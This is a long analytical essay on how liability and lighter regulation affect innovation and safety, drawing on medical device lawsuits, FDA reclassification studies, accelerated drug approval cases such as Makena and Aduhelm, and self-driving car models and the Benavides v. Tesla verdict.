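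The devices that firms introduced during the lawsuits had fewer reported problems than their earlier ones, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. Devices introduced after the lawsuits did better still. This evidence has a serious gap, because nobody records how many patients receive each device, so a fall in reports could mean that the device is safer or that fewer people have it. The share of serious reports depends less on sales, but it would also fall if doctors stopped using the devices on their sickest patients. The rise in safety patents does not depend on usage, but measuring it required matching patents to device categories by hand, and the rise ended with the litigation.

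### Hidden reports and *Riegel* as tests of cause

Lawsuits usually follow a device failure, and the maker might have introduced fewer products even if nobody had sued. Galasso and Luo found two changes that made lawsuits more or less likely for reasons other than the quality of the device.

The FDA normally publishes reports of device injuries and malfunctions, and plaintiffs' lawyers search them for possible cases. But from 1999 to 2019, it let makers in about 100 product categories file summary reports that it did not release. It had received 5.8 million of them by the time Kaiser Health News exposed the practice in 2019. Two devices with equally bad records could therefore look very different to a lawyer. Lawsuits rose with the number of public reports but were unrelated to the number of hidden ones. When Galasso and Luo used only the variation in lawsuits that came from hidden reporting,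 they found that lawsuits reduced new products by more than they had first estimated.

Firms could choose whether to use the hidden system, so a second test used only whether a firm was likely to have known about it, along with its numbers of reports. The result held. One remaining objection is that doctors can also read public reports and may stop buying a device because of them. A firm that expected lower sales would introduce fewer products even if nobody sued.

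The other test used *Riegel*. Lawsuits against Class III devices fell after 2008 compared with lawsuits against high-risk Class II devices, which the ruling did not protect. The test used this difference to estimate how much litigation reduced new products, and the estimate was again larger than the original one. The Class III lawsuits that continued after *Riegel* no longer coincided with fewer new devices. Many of them probably alleged manufacturing faults, which give a firm less reason to delay a new design. The test assumes that nothing else in those years affected the two classes differently. But the financial crisis began at about the same time, and it may have been harder on Class III projects because they cost more.

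*Riegel* is the permissive ruling in this industry, and this evidence partly supports those who defend it. Immunity removes a cause of delay, because a maker can replace an old design without worrying that a jury will hear about it. But the study estimated the ruling's effect on lawsuits and, through them, on new products, and did not estimate its effect on injuries. The same authors found more safety research and apparently safer devices when firms were being sued, and a firm with immunity no longer faces that pressure. It is still unclear whether patients gained or lost on balance after 2008.

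### When the FDA relaxed its review

Other permissive signals came from the FDA, which sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class. Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare these device types with similar ones that stayed in the same class. The three groups of changes relevant here differed in whether makers lost protection from lawsuits.

| Change in review | Protection from lawsuits | Innovation | Serious harm |
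|---|---|---|---|
| Strict to moderate (Class III to II), 12 device types | Largely kept | Patents up 140%, new devices up 315% | No significant change overall, but more hospitalizations in the main comparison |
| Moderate to almost none (Class II to I), 1996 and 1998 | Lost, on Rogers's account | Patents up 62%, though not statistically significant in the main comparison | Fell |
| Moderate to almost none (Class II to I), 2015 | Most devices already had none | About five more new firms a year filing patents for each device type | No significant change |

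The FDA moved the 12 device types, which include daily-wear soft contact lenses, from strict to moderate review on its own initiative. Rogers left out cases in which companies had asked for the change, because a company is most likely to ask when it has a product ready to sell. The number of new devices rose from about one a year per device type to about four. Firms with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, and those with the most by about 50%, which suggests that the old rules had kept out newcomers in particular.

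The safety result for these devices is less reassuring than "no significant change" implies. In Rogers's preferred comparison, hospitalizations for each device type rose by about three a year, from an average of one every four years, a statistically significant increase. Deaths also rose, though the evidence is weaker. A device that becomes more common will produce more reports even if it is no more dangerous, and Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to medical procedures, too few to adjust for use. With so few cases, the study could easily miss a real increase in risk.

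In 1996 and 1998, regulators moved simpler products such as ventilator tubing from moderate review to almost none. Rogers estimates that hospitalizations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been, and deaths perhaps 40% to 70% lower. About seven years after the change, recalls also fell below those of comparable devices, and eventually were about half as high. The yearly chance that someone filed a safety-related patent for a given device type roughly doubled. Prices for medical procedures using the devices fell by about a third, although Rogers could measure this for only 15 device types.

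Devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them. Rogers's explanation is that a maker whose Class II device had passed review could use that fact as a defence in court. When the FDA dropped the review, the maker lost the defence and could expect to pay for more of the harm. The change loosened regulation before sale but increased liability afterwards. Large firms reacted most. The chance that a large firm filed a safety-related patent rose by more than 150%, and serious events fell less at small firms. This fits the judgment-proof problem, in which small firms can escape large damages through bankruptcy. The share of lawsuits against small device firms that ended in bankruptcy also rose sharply.

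The 2015 changes help to test this explanation. The FDA removed review from more than 200 Class II device types, but most of their makers had no legal defence left to lose, because *Lohr* had weakened it in 1996 and *Riegel* had restored it mainly for devices with specific federal requirements. If competition, new firms or less paperwork had caused the earlier improvement, it should have appeared again in 2015. More new firms entered than before, but hospitalizations, deaths and recalls did not change. This suggests that liability caused the earlier improvement. Removing review also did no measurable harm when patients could already sue.

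Two events in the 1990s make the explanation less certain. First, makers' own reports entered the FDA's database of injuries only in 1996, just as the first of these devices lost their review. The affected devices had averaged 0.14 reported hospitalizations a year, and the estimated fall was 1.8 a year, so the result mostly means that reports rose less for these devices than for others as the database grew. Rogers answers that reports from sources other than makers also fell, and that recalls, which come from separate records, followed the same pattern. The lack of a change in 2015 is weaker evidence against this problem, because a distortion caused by the database's expansion in 1996 would not have recurred. Second, *Lohr* had already weakened the legal defence for Class II devices in general before the 1998 round, so it is uncertain how much of the defence the FDA's action removed.

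### Lighter review for older devices

Rogers also compared how the share of serious reports changed after reclassification with how long each type of device had been in use. When devices moved from strict to moderate review, safety tended to worsen for types less than about 30 years old and improve for older ones. When moderate review was removed, the dividing age was about 63 years. More than 80% of current Class III device types are over 30 years old, and about a quarter of Class II types are over 63.

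These thresholds are rough because each is the point where a straight line through scattered data crosses zero, and because an AI model supplied many of the introduction dates. When Rogers repeated the analysis with the number of serious events, the link with age was weak for the move to moderate review and not statistically significant for the removal of review. The general idea is more convincing than the exact ages. Early in a device's life, makers and regulators are still discovering how it fails, so they learn more from testing before sale. Later, they know the common failures and have written standards to prevent them.

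The evidence from devices therefore gives limited support to the tolerance argument. The FDA had collected about ten years of data from contact lenses that had passed strict review before it relaxed its rules for them. Experience with the product made lighter rules reasonable, as defenders of tolerance would expect, but patients were using tested lenses while that experience accumulated. For younger devices, Rogers's estimates suggest that early relaxation brought more innovation and more harm.

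The four studies also indicate that liability changes both what firms work on and how much they do. Lawsuits against device designers moved research towards safety but also delayed new products, and caps on doctors' liability reduced inventions in the fields with the most malpractice claims. Lawsuits against a supplier that could not change the design mainly led it to leave the market. Lighter review had the safest results where the device was old and its maker could be sued. Rogers suggests requiring small device firms to carry liability insurance or, if they don't have it, having the FDA wait longer before relaxing its review.

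## Drugs sold before their benefit is proved: accelerated approval

For some serious diseases, the FDA lets a company sell a drug before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run a trial to find out, and its right to sell the drug depends on producing that evidence by an agreed date. The FDA created this route, called accelerated approval, in 1992, after the HIV/AIDS epidemic had shown how long patients waited for new drugs under the ordinary rules. No other American rule comes so close to a real test of the tolerance argument, although here early sales should pay for finding out whether the product works rather than for improving it.

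### How the pathway works

The FDA normally approves a drug on evidence about how patients feel, function or survive. Under accelerated approval, the company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in that doctors can measure sooner, such as tumour shrinkage. Some surrogates are so well tested that the FDA accepts them even for ordinary approval, as it does LDL cholesterol for heart disease (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). The surrogates used for accelerated approval have less evidence behind them and need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

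The surrogate measures used for accelerated approval can mislead because they measure a drug's intended effect and leave out its harms. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues link the lack of any gain in survival to deaths caused by the treatment.

After approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, and most companies give it up when the agency asks. A company that refuses can demand a hearing, but only three have done so. An approval covers a particular use of a drug, known as an indication, so a company can lose approval for one use and keep selling the drug for others.

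### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a drug earns $500 million a year and its confirmatory trial has a 40% chance of ending sales (both figures are invented). Until the trial ends, the firm earns the full $500 million a year. Its expected revenue after the trial is 60% of that, or $300 million a year. Each year of delay therefore adds $200 million in expected revenue and postpones the cost of the trial.

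A good trial result can raise sales, which gives the firm a reason to finish the trial sooner. Insurers may drop restrictions, and the FDA may approve the drug for more patients. If success would add $400 million a year to the current $500 million, a 60% chance of success gives the firm an expected $540 million a year, so a year's delay costs it $40 million.

| Chance that the trial ends sales | Value of a year's delay if success adds no sales | Value of a year's delay if success adds $400 million a year |
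|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | −$310 million |
| 40% | $200 million | −$40 million |
| 80% | $400 million | $320 million |

A firm with a good drug has reason to finish its trial quickly, but a firm that doubts its drug gains by delaying, even though its patients most need the answer. A deadline corrects this only if missing it is expensive. Suppose the FDA might suspend sales for a year when a trial is late. A firm whose drug has a 40% chance of failing, and which expects no extra sales from a successful trial, would still gain by delaying unless the chance of suspension were above 40%. That threshold rises with the drug's chance of failure.

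### How often the evidence arrived

In 2022, the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, published *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, which covers the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials. Of the 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs covered by those 35 approvals.

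That count leaves out trials that companies finished late. Of the 177 trials required for approvals granted between January 2012 and July 2021, 54% missed their due date, according to a study by law professor Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues that was reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue requirements as of January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, including one that was nearly five years late. The Inspector General counted approvals while Dardouri and DiStefano counted individual requirements, so the drop from 35 to 24 is only a rough sign of improvement.

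A trial can also finish on time without settling whether a drug helps patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer indications granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 20 had been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality, 19 had not, and seven had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without either benefit having been shown.

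The same authors found that only 19 of all 48 conversions of cancer indications approved from 2013 to 2023 relied on longer survival. Another 21 relied on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, seven on tumour shrinkage, and one went through despite a negative trial. Some of these drugs may help patients more than the trials could show. In many trials, for example, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which narrows any difference in survival. But a conversion is hard to reverse, and Cliff pointed out in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA gives up much of its leverage over a company when it grants one.

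Trials of weaker drugs took longer, as the invented example predicts. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines 102 cancer indications that the FDA had converted to regular approval. Those whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival took a median of 2.15 years to reach regular approval, and the others took 3.70 years. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning at first approval took 4.61 years, against 2.90 for the rest. This doesn't prove that firms with doubtful drugs stalled, because a large effect shows up with fewer patients and shorter follow-up. Trials of good drugs would therefore finish sooner even if every firm tried equally hard.

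### Makena: twelve years on the market

Makena was an injection of a synthetic hormone, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. The evidence was a trial from 1999 to 2002 in which fewer of the treated women gave birth before 37 weeks. Researchers had not designed that trial to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one.

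The second trial enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first. It failed in 2019 because the drug neither reduced early births nor improved the health of newborns. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, and nine days later the company asked for a hearing. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to hold it.

*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) sets out both sides' arguments. Covis Pharma, which then owned Makena, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and that its disappointing result did not cancel the earlier success. The FDA's drug centre replied that it had looked for and found no benefit in any group of women identified in the trial's plan, including Black women and American women. The FDA's outside advisers voted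 15–0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit to newborns, and 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena prevented early births.

After the vote Covis offered to withdraw the drug but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused to wait and ended the approval in April 2023. Fortune (2023) noted that the agency had never before formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. (With Avastin, the FDA had removed only the breast cancer use.)

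Without the required trial, doctors might still be giving Makena to pregnant women. But the result came eight years after approval, and the FDA took four more years to act on it. A company that contests a withdrawal keeps earning revenue from the drug during the dispute. Makena's dispute lasted 30 months from proposal to decision. Over a dispute that long, the invented drug would earn $1.25 billion in sales.

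Selling the drug also made it harder to study. In FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), the drug centre argued that only another randomised trial against a placebo could show whether Makena worked, and that nobody could run one while it remained approved. Makena had become the standard treatment, and few women at risk of losing a baby would accept the chance of getting a placebo. The same problem probably helps explain why most women in the second trial lived abroad. Wide use could not supply the missing data either, because prescriptions without a comparison group cannot show whether a drug prevents something that often doesn't happen anyway.

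### Aduhelm and the power of the payer

Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, reached the market in June 2021 after the FDA's advisers had voted against ordinary approval. The agency switched to accelerated approval because Aduhelm cleared amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. It relied on this surrogate measure even though trials had already measured patients' decline directly, with unconvincing results. Three advisers resigned. Clearing plaque was also a doubtful predictor of benefit, since only two of eight plaque-clearing antibodies that companies have taken through large trials showed any sign of slowing cognitive decline, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

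Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. Medicare would have paid for most patients, so it controlled most of the revenue. It then limited coverage of Aduhelm and similar drugs to people taking part in approved research. This required evidence that the FDA had not insisted on. Aduhelm has since left the market, and the limited coverage was probably one reason.

A later investigation suggests such cases were not typical. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and found problems with three. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) lists them as Aduhelm, Makena and eteplirsen, a drug for the fatal muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

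### The 2022 reform

Congress tightened the terms in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can use a quicker procedure to withdraw approvals. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA said it generally intends to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval. It will treat a trial as under way if patients have begun to enrol, the company has set a realistic completion date, and the work is progressing towards it. The law firm Gibson Dunn warned companies in *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) that they would have to spend heavily before earning anything from the drug.

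The best argument for the rule comes from drugs approved before it existed. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, indications with a confirmatory trial already running at first approval reached regular approval in a median of 2.78 years, compared with 5.59 years for the others. Part of the gap comes from the trials' head start, and part may arise because the companies most confident in their drugs are likely to begin trials early. The rule may also have less effect than the gap suggests, because 81 of the 102 indications already had a trial running.

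The cancer drug Folotyn is an example of what the rule is meant to prevent. The FDA approved it in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Folotyn then became part of standard care, which made it harder to recruit patients for a trial, and the drug later changed owners. After 14 years the company still had not finished a confirmatory trial, and the current one should end in 2030.

The reform's effect is hard to measure so far. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since. They also cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. But the FDA began reviewing old cancer approvals before Congress acted, so the law cannot explain all of these changes. A recent average may also look short because it omits drugs whose trials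 are still running.

Individual cases are encouraging. The maker of Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, contested its withdrawal under the new procedure and lost in seven months. In June 2026 Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced that its lung cancer drug Zepzelca, which had had accelerated approval since 2020, had failed a trial of 724 people. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the approval ended less than four months later. Patients on Zepzelca alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for patients on older chemotherapy, but had far fewer severe side effects. Jazz kept a separate approval for another use of the drug, so it had less reason to contest the withdrawal than Covis did.

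The FDA still makes exceptions, letting some companies start enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial after approval. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a treatment for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The company did not have to start enrolling patients until early 2026. It had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher for a faster FDA review, which it would receive on approval. The tolerance argument is close to literally true for a firm like this, because without permission to sell the drug it may have no money to produce the evidence. Companies and patient advocates likewise argued in Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn't Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval* that a blanket requirement could hold back research on rare diseases.

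The stricter terms for accelerated approval do not cover studies that the FDA requires with ordinary approvals. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that the company had enrolled only 21 by late 2025. The study was supposed to assess harms including liver damage, and the FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of it that the drug possibly or probably caused.

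### What patients gained from early access

Defenders of the pathway can point to early HIV treatments approved through it, and to Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia. Merck says accelerated approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Outside cancer, the time saved averaged about 4.5 years, and the FDA converted three-quarters of the approvals to full approval, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, judge the programme largely successful because half of all approvals had been converted, after a median of 3.2 years. They work for Amgen, which sells drugs approved this way, but their count is close to other researchers' figures.

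*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of the benefit. They modelled survival among 178,708 Medicare patients who received cancer drugs for 90 indications during the early-access period, and estimated a gain of 76,164 years of life. That averages about five months per patient, but three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and fewer than half of the patients received a drug that lengthened life. About 17% received drugs for uses that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

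This calculation assumes that, without accelerated approval, patients would have received each drug when its confirmatory evidence arrived. The true gain may be smaller, because a company that could not sell its drug until it had finished the trial would have had a strong reason to finish sooner. But some companies might never have developed their drugs without accelerated approval, and the estimate leaves out that loss.

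It is much less certain how many drugs exist only because of the pathway. Kaltenboeck and colleagues argue that it gave small biotechnology companies a practical way to earn revenue sooner, and that it now covers treatments that firms might not otherwise develop. Their evidence is mainly interviews and individual cases, without a comparison group. Companies have also won ordinary approval for major rare-disease treatments, such as Spinraza for spinal muscular atrophy.

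Early revenue can support a company for years before it is clear whether its product works, as the case of Sarepta Therapeutics, the maker of eteplirsen, shows. The FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016 although the drug had raised dystrophin, the muscle protein that patients lack, to less than 1% of its normal level. Senior FDA staff had thought about 10% would be needed. Sarepta has since developed several related products, which fits the claim that sales fund further work. But it missed the deadline for eteplirsen's confirmatory evidence and still sells the drug. In November 2025 it published trials of two similar drugs, neither of which had significantly improved patients' ability to climb stairs.

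### Which terms made firms produce the evidence

Early sales reliably brought in money. An analysis for NPR by the price-comparison company GoodRx found that drugs with accelerated approval had 26% more price increases over ten years than other medicines (Michigan Public, 2022). The evidence of benefit, however, came almost entirely from trials, which companies could have started before the first sale. Starting trials early therefore matters more for these drugs than for a product that improves through use, and it avoids the recruitment problem that slowed Folotyn's trials.

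Deadlines alone did much less. Folotyn stayed on sale for 14 years without a finished trial, so a company watching the FDA could reasonably see almost no risk of losing a drug for lateness. The wording of the condition also mattered. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs approved from 2012 to 2017 and finds that, for 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. A company could complete such a trial on time and still not show that patients lived longer or felt better.

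Payers could encourage firms to finish their trials by paying less for unproven drugs, even if the FDA is unwilling to withdraw them. Several of the insurers Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed wanted lower prices until confirmatory trials were complete. In the invented example, halving the price until the trial is finished would cut yearly revenue to $250 million. Finishing the trial would bring an expected $300 million, so each year of delay would cost the firm $50 million instead of earning it $200 million. The lower price would also leave less money for the trial, a loss that a large company could absorb more easily than the maker of a drug for 150 patients.

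## Driver assistance and self-driving cars

A drug company can usually test its product before selling it. Developers of self-driving cars say they can do this only in part, because driving software improves with experience and only a large fleet on public roads encounters enough rare situations. Researchers have modeled this claim formally, and there is now a record of how three American companies responded to crashes, lawsuits and regulators.

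A driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road and remains the driver. Waymo's taxis, like those that Cruise used to run, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. After a crash, the maker of an assisted car can blame the person driving, but a company that runs driverless taxis has no other driver to blame.

### Launching early or late

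*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND, uses a model to compare launching self-driving cars early with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. Buyers are wary at first, and the cars take 40 years to reach 80% of all miles travelled. By 2035 they are about 90% safer than human drivers, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators insist on near-perfection, so sales start only in 2040. Buyers then adopt the cars faster, within 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. An early launch saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

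A much simpler calculation gives similar proportions. It assumes that human drivers would cause 37,000 deaths a year, and that self-driving cars' share of travel and their safety both rise linearly. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Start of sales | Safety compared with human drivers | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer at first, 90% safer by 2035 | 780,000 |
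| 2020 | 10% safer at first, 90% safer by 2040 | 760,000 |
| 2020 | 20% more dangerous at first, 90% safer by 2035 | 770,000 |
| 2020 | 10% safer, with no later improvement | 90,000 |
| 2040 | 90% safer from the start | 400,000 |

Kalra and Groves assume that the cars start out safer than people. This assumption has a limited effect on total deaths because few people own the cars in the early years. Cars that began 20% more dangerous would cause nearly 200 extra deaths in their first three years, but would later prevent many times that number. Some of the people killed would be pedestrians, who never chose to buy the car.

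Improvement matters far more. If the cars stay 10% safer than human drivers, launching early saves less than a quarter as many lives as waiting. On these figures, an early launch saves more lives than a late one only if the cars become at least 46% safer than human drivers by 2035. RAND says the cars improve because their software learns from the miles it covers, so a bigger fleet learns faster. But RAND's delayed cars also become 90% safer, just five years after the early ones. Removing that five-year advantage, as in the second row of the table, hardly changes the total. Most of the gain from launching early therefore comes from replacing human drivers sooner, and very little from learning faster.

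RAND's result is therefore a strong argument against demanding perfection from a product that is sure to improve, but it doesn't show that permission to sell causes the improvement, because the model doesn't include a company deciding how much to spend on safety. Kalra did not recommend that cars go on sale as soon as they are slightly better than people. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right moment was probably somewhere between that point and perfection. She and Groves also noted that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It says that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

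### How liability changes the pace of improvement

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a firm that can develop a self-driving car to compete with ordinary cars. The firm builds up a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, by spending on research, and the stock loses value if the spending stops. A larger stock lowers the car's accident rate, α(*S*). When an accident causes damage *D*, the firm pays a fraction β of it under strict liability. The buyer is responsible for the rest but may not be able to pay all of it.

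Safety knowledge is worth something to the firm for two reasons. It lowers the liability cost of every car sold, and it attracts buyers. In simplified form, the value of a little more knowledge is

−α′(*S*) × (β*dQ* + *mn*),

where −α′(*S*) is the resulting fall in the accident rate, *d* is the damage that a given fall prevents over a car's life, *Q* is the number of cars the firm expects to sell, *m* is its profit on each car, and *n* is the number of buyers that the fall attracts.

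Raising β, the firm's share of liability, strengthens the first reason in proportion to sales. It also makes the car more expensive, which reduces *Q* and *m*. And it reduces *n*, because buyers who bear less of the damage care less about accidents. In the early years the firm expects few sales, so these reductions outweigh the gain and it invests less. Later, when sales are large, it invests more.

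Dawid and Muehlheusser fitted the model to the American car market. For the first eight years, the firm that faced no extra liability had the most safety knowledge. The firm with the heaviest liability took 20 years to overtake it, but its cars ended up the safest. A firm that had to pay more than 29% of the damage never developed the car. The order of events is more informative than the 29% figure, which is only an illustration because they chose the cost of research so that such a limit would exist.

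A negligence rule avoids the delay. In the model, meeting a set safety standard removes all of the firm's liability at once, so the firm hurries to meet it. A law that bans sales of cars below the same standard has much the same effect. But once the firm has met the standard, it has no legal reason to make its cars safer, and in the long run they are exactly as safe as they would be with no extra liability.

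In this model, ordinary cars have 7.4 accidents a year per 100 cars. With no extra liability, the firm launches its self-driving cars when they have about 12, because some customers like being driven enough to accept the risk. Even the negligence standard that did the most good overall allows about 8.5. Using the model to argue for lighter liability therefore means accepting the sale of cars that crash more often than human drivers do.

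The model's case for light liability also assumes that buyers know how risky the car is, so it weakens if they overestimate what the car can do. Whether Tesla's customers did so is central to the company's legal troubles.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while pressing the accelerator. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

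McGee settled with the victims. According to Electrek (2026), an electric-car news site, Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer and went to trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to Insurance Journal, it was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it.

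Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation. In July 2026, the Chamber and three other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the tolerance argument in legal terms.

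The plaintiffs said that the car lacked a restriction on the roads where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019, that braking for objects beside the road would produce false alarms, and that jurors judge old designs by what has since become normal. It also points out that the plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needed these features, so Tesla could have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance. The Chamber calls this incentive an "innovation tax".

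The history of the technology weakens part of this argument. General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017 with a camera that watched the driver and a restriction to mapped highways. That year, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board asked Tesla and other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. Two of the three features were therefore on sale, and federal investigators had recommended similar safeguards, 19 months before the Key Largo crash. Limiting where Autopilot worked would probably have been cheap, though it would have made the product less attractive. The Chamber's point about braking for off-lane obstacles is stronger.

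The Chamber also describes Autopilot as technology that improves safety. There is good evidence that automatic emergency braking, which many cars have and which works while a person drives, makes driving safer. The evidence is much weaker for systems that take over the steering. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes. A ruling that discouraged them might make driving somewhat less convenient but lead to few additional deaths.

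Washington Legal Foundation (2026), another group supporting Tesla, focuses on the punitive damages, arguing that Florida law rules them out when a maker followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was not mainly to blame. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash in 2025. Both groups say that if the judges allow punitive damages at all, a state cap limits them to three times the compensation that Tesla itself owes. Judge Bloom instead applied the cap to the victims' total losses of about $129 million, including McGee's share, which puts the $200 million punitive award well within it.

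The outcome would greatly change what Tesla pays for this crash.

| Possible result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Share of the victims' total losses |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla wins outright | $0 | 0% |
| Compensation only | $42.6 million | 33% |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's compensation | $85.1 million | 66% |
| Punitive damages of three times Tesla's compensation | $170.3 million | 132% |
| Verdict stands | $242.6 million | 188% |

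A share of 188% in one crash can be reasonable because a company deciding how much to spend on safety considers all its crashes, including those that never lead to a claim. If Tesla paid 188% of the losses in one of ten similar crashes and nothing in the others, it would bear 19% of the total. This is the economic case for punitive damages. The case against them is that juries award them unpredictably, so a company cannot tell how much its care will save it.

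Florida lawmakers and officials have also tried to reduce the risk for carmakers. The state's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A bill to limit liability for advanced driving systems died in a state senate committee in March 2026. Electrek also reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Without that data, a jury or anyone trying to learn from the crash would have found it harder to judge the system.

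In September 2026 Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a parked fire engine with Autopilot on. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Tesla has settled such suits faster since the Florida verdict, including one in June over a pedestrian's death. The terms of the Mendoza settlement are secret. Settlements raise the cost of crashes to Tesla, which should encourage it to prevent them, but they also keep evidence about the system from juries and the public.

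### A new name or a new system

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a separate case about Tesla's marketing. In December 2025 it announced that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The second term was the name of Tesla's more advanced system, which also needs a person watching the road. Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the DMV gave it time to comply.

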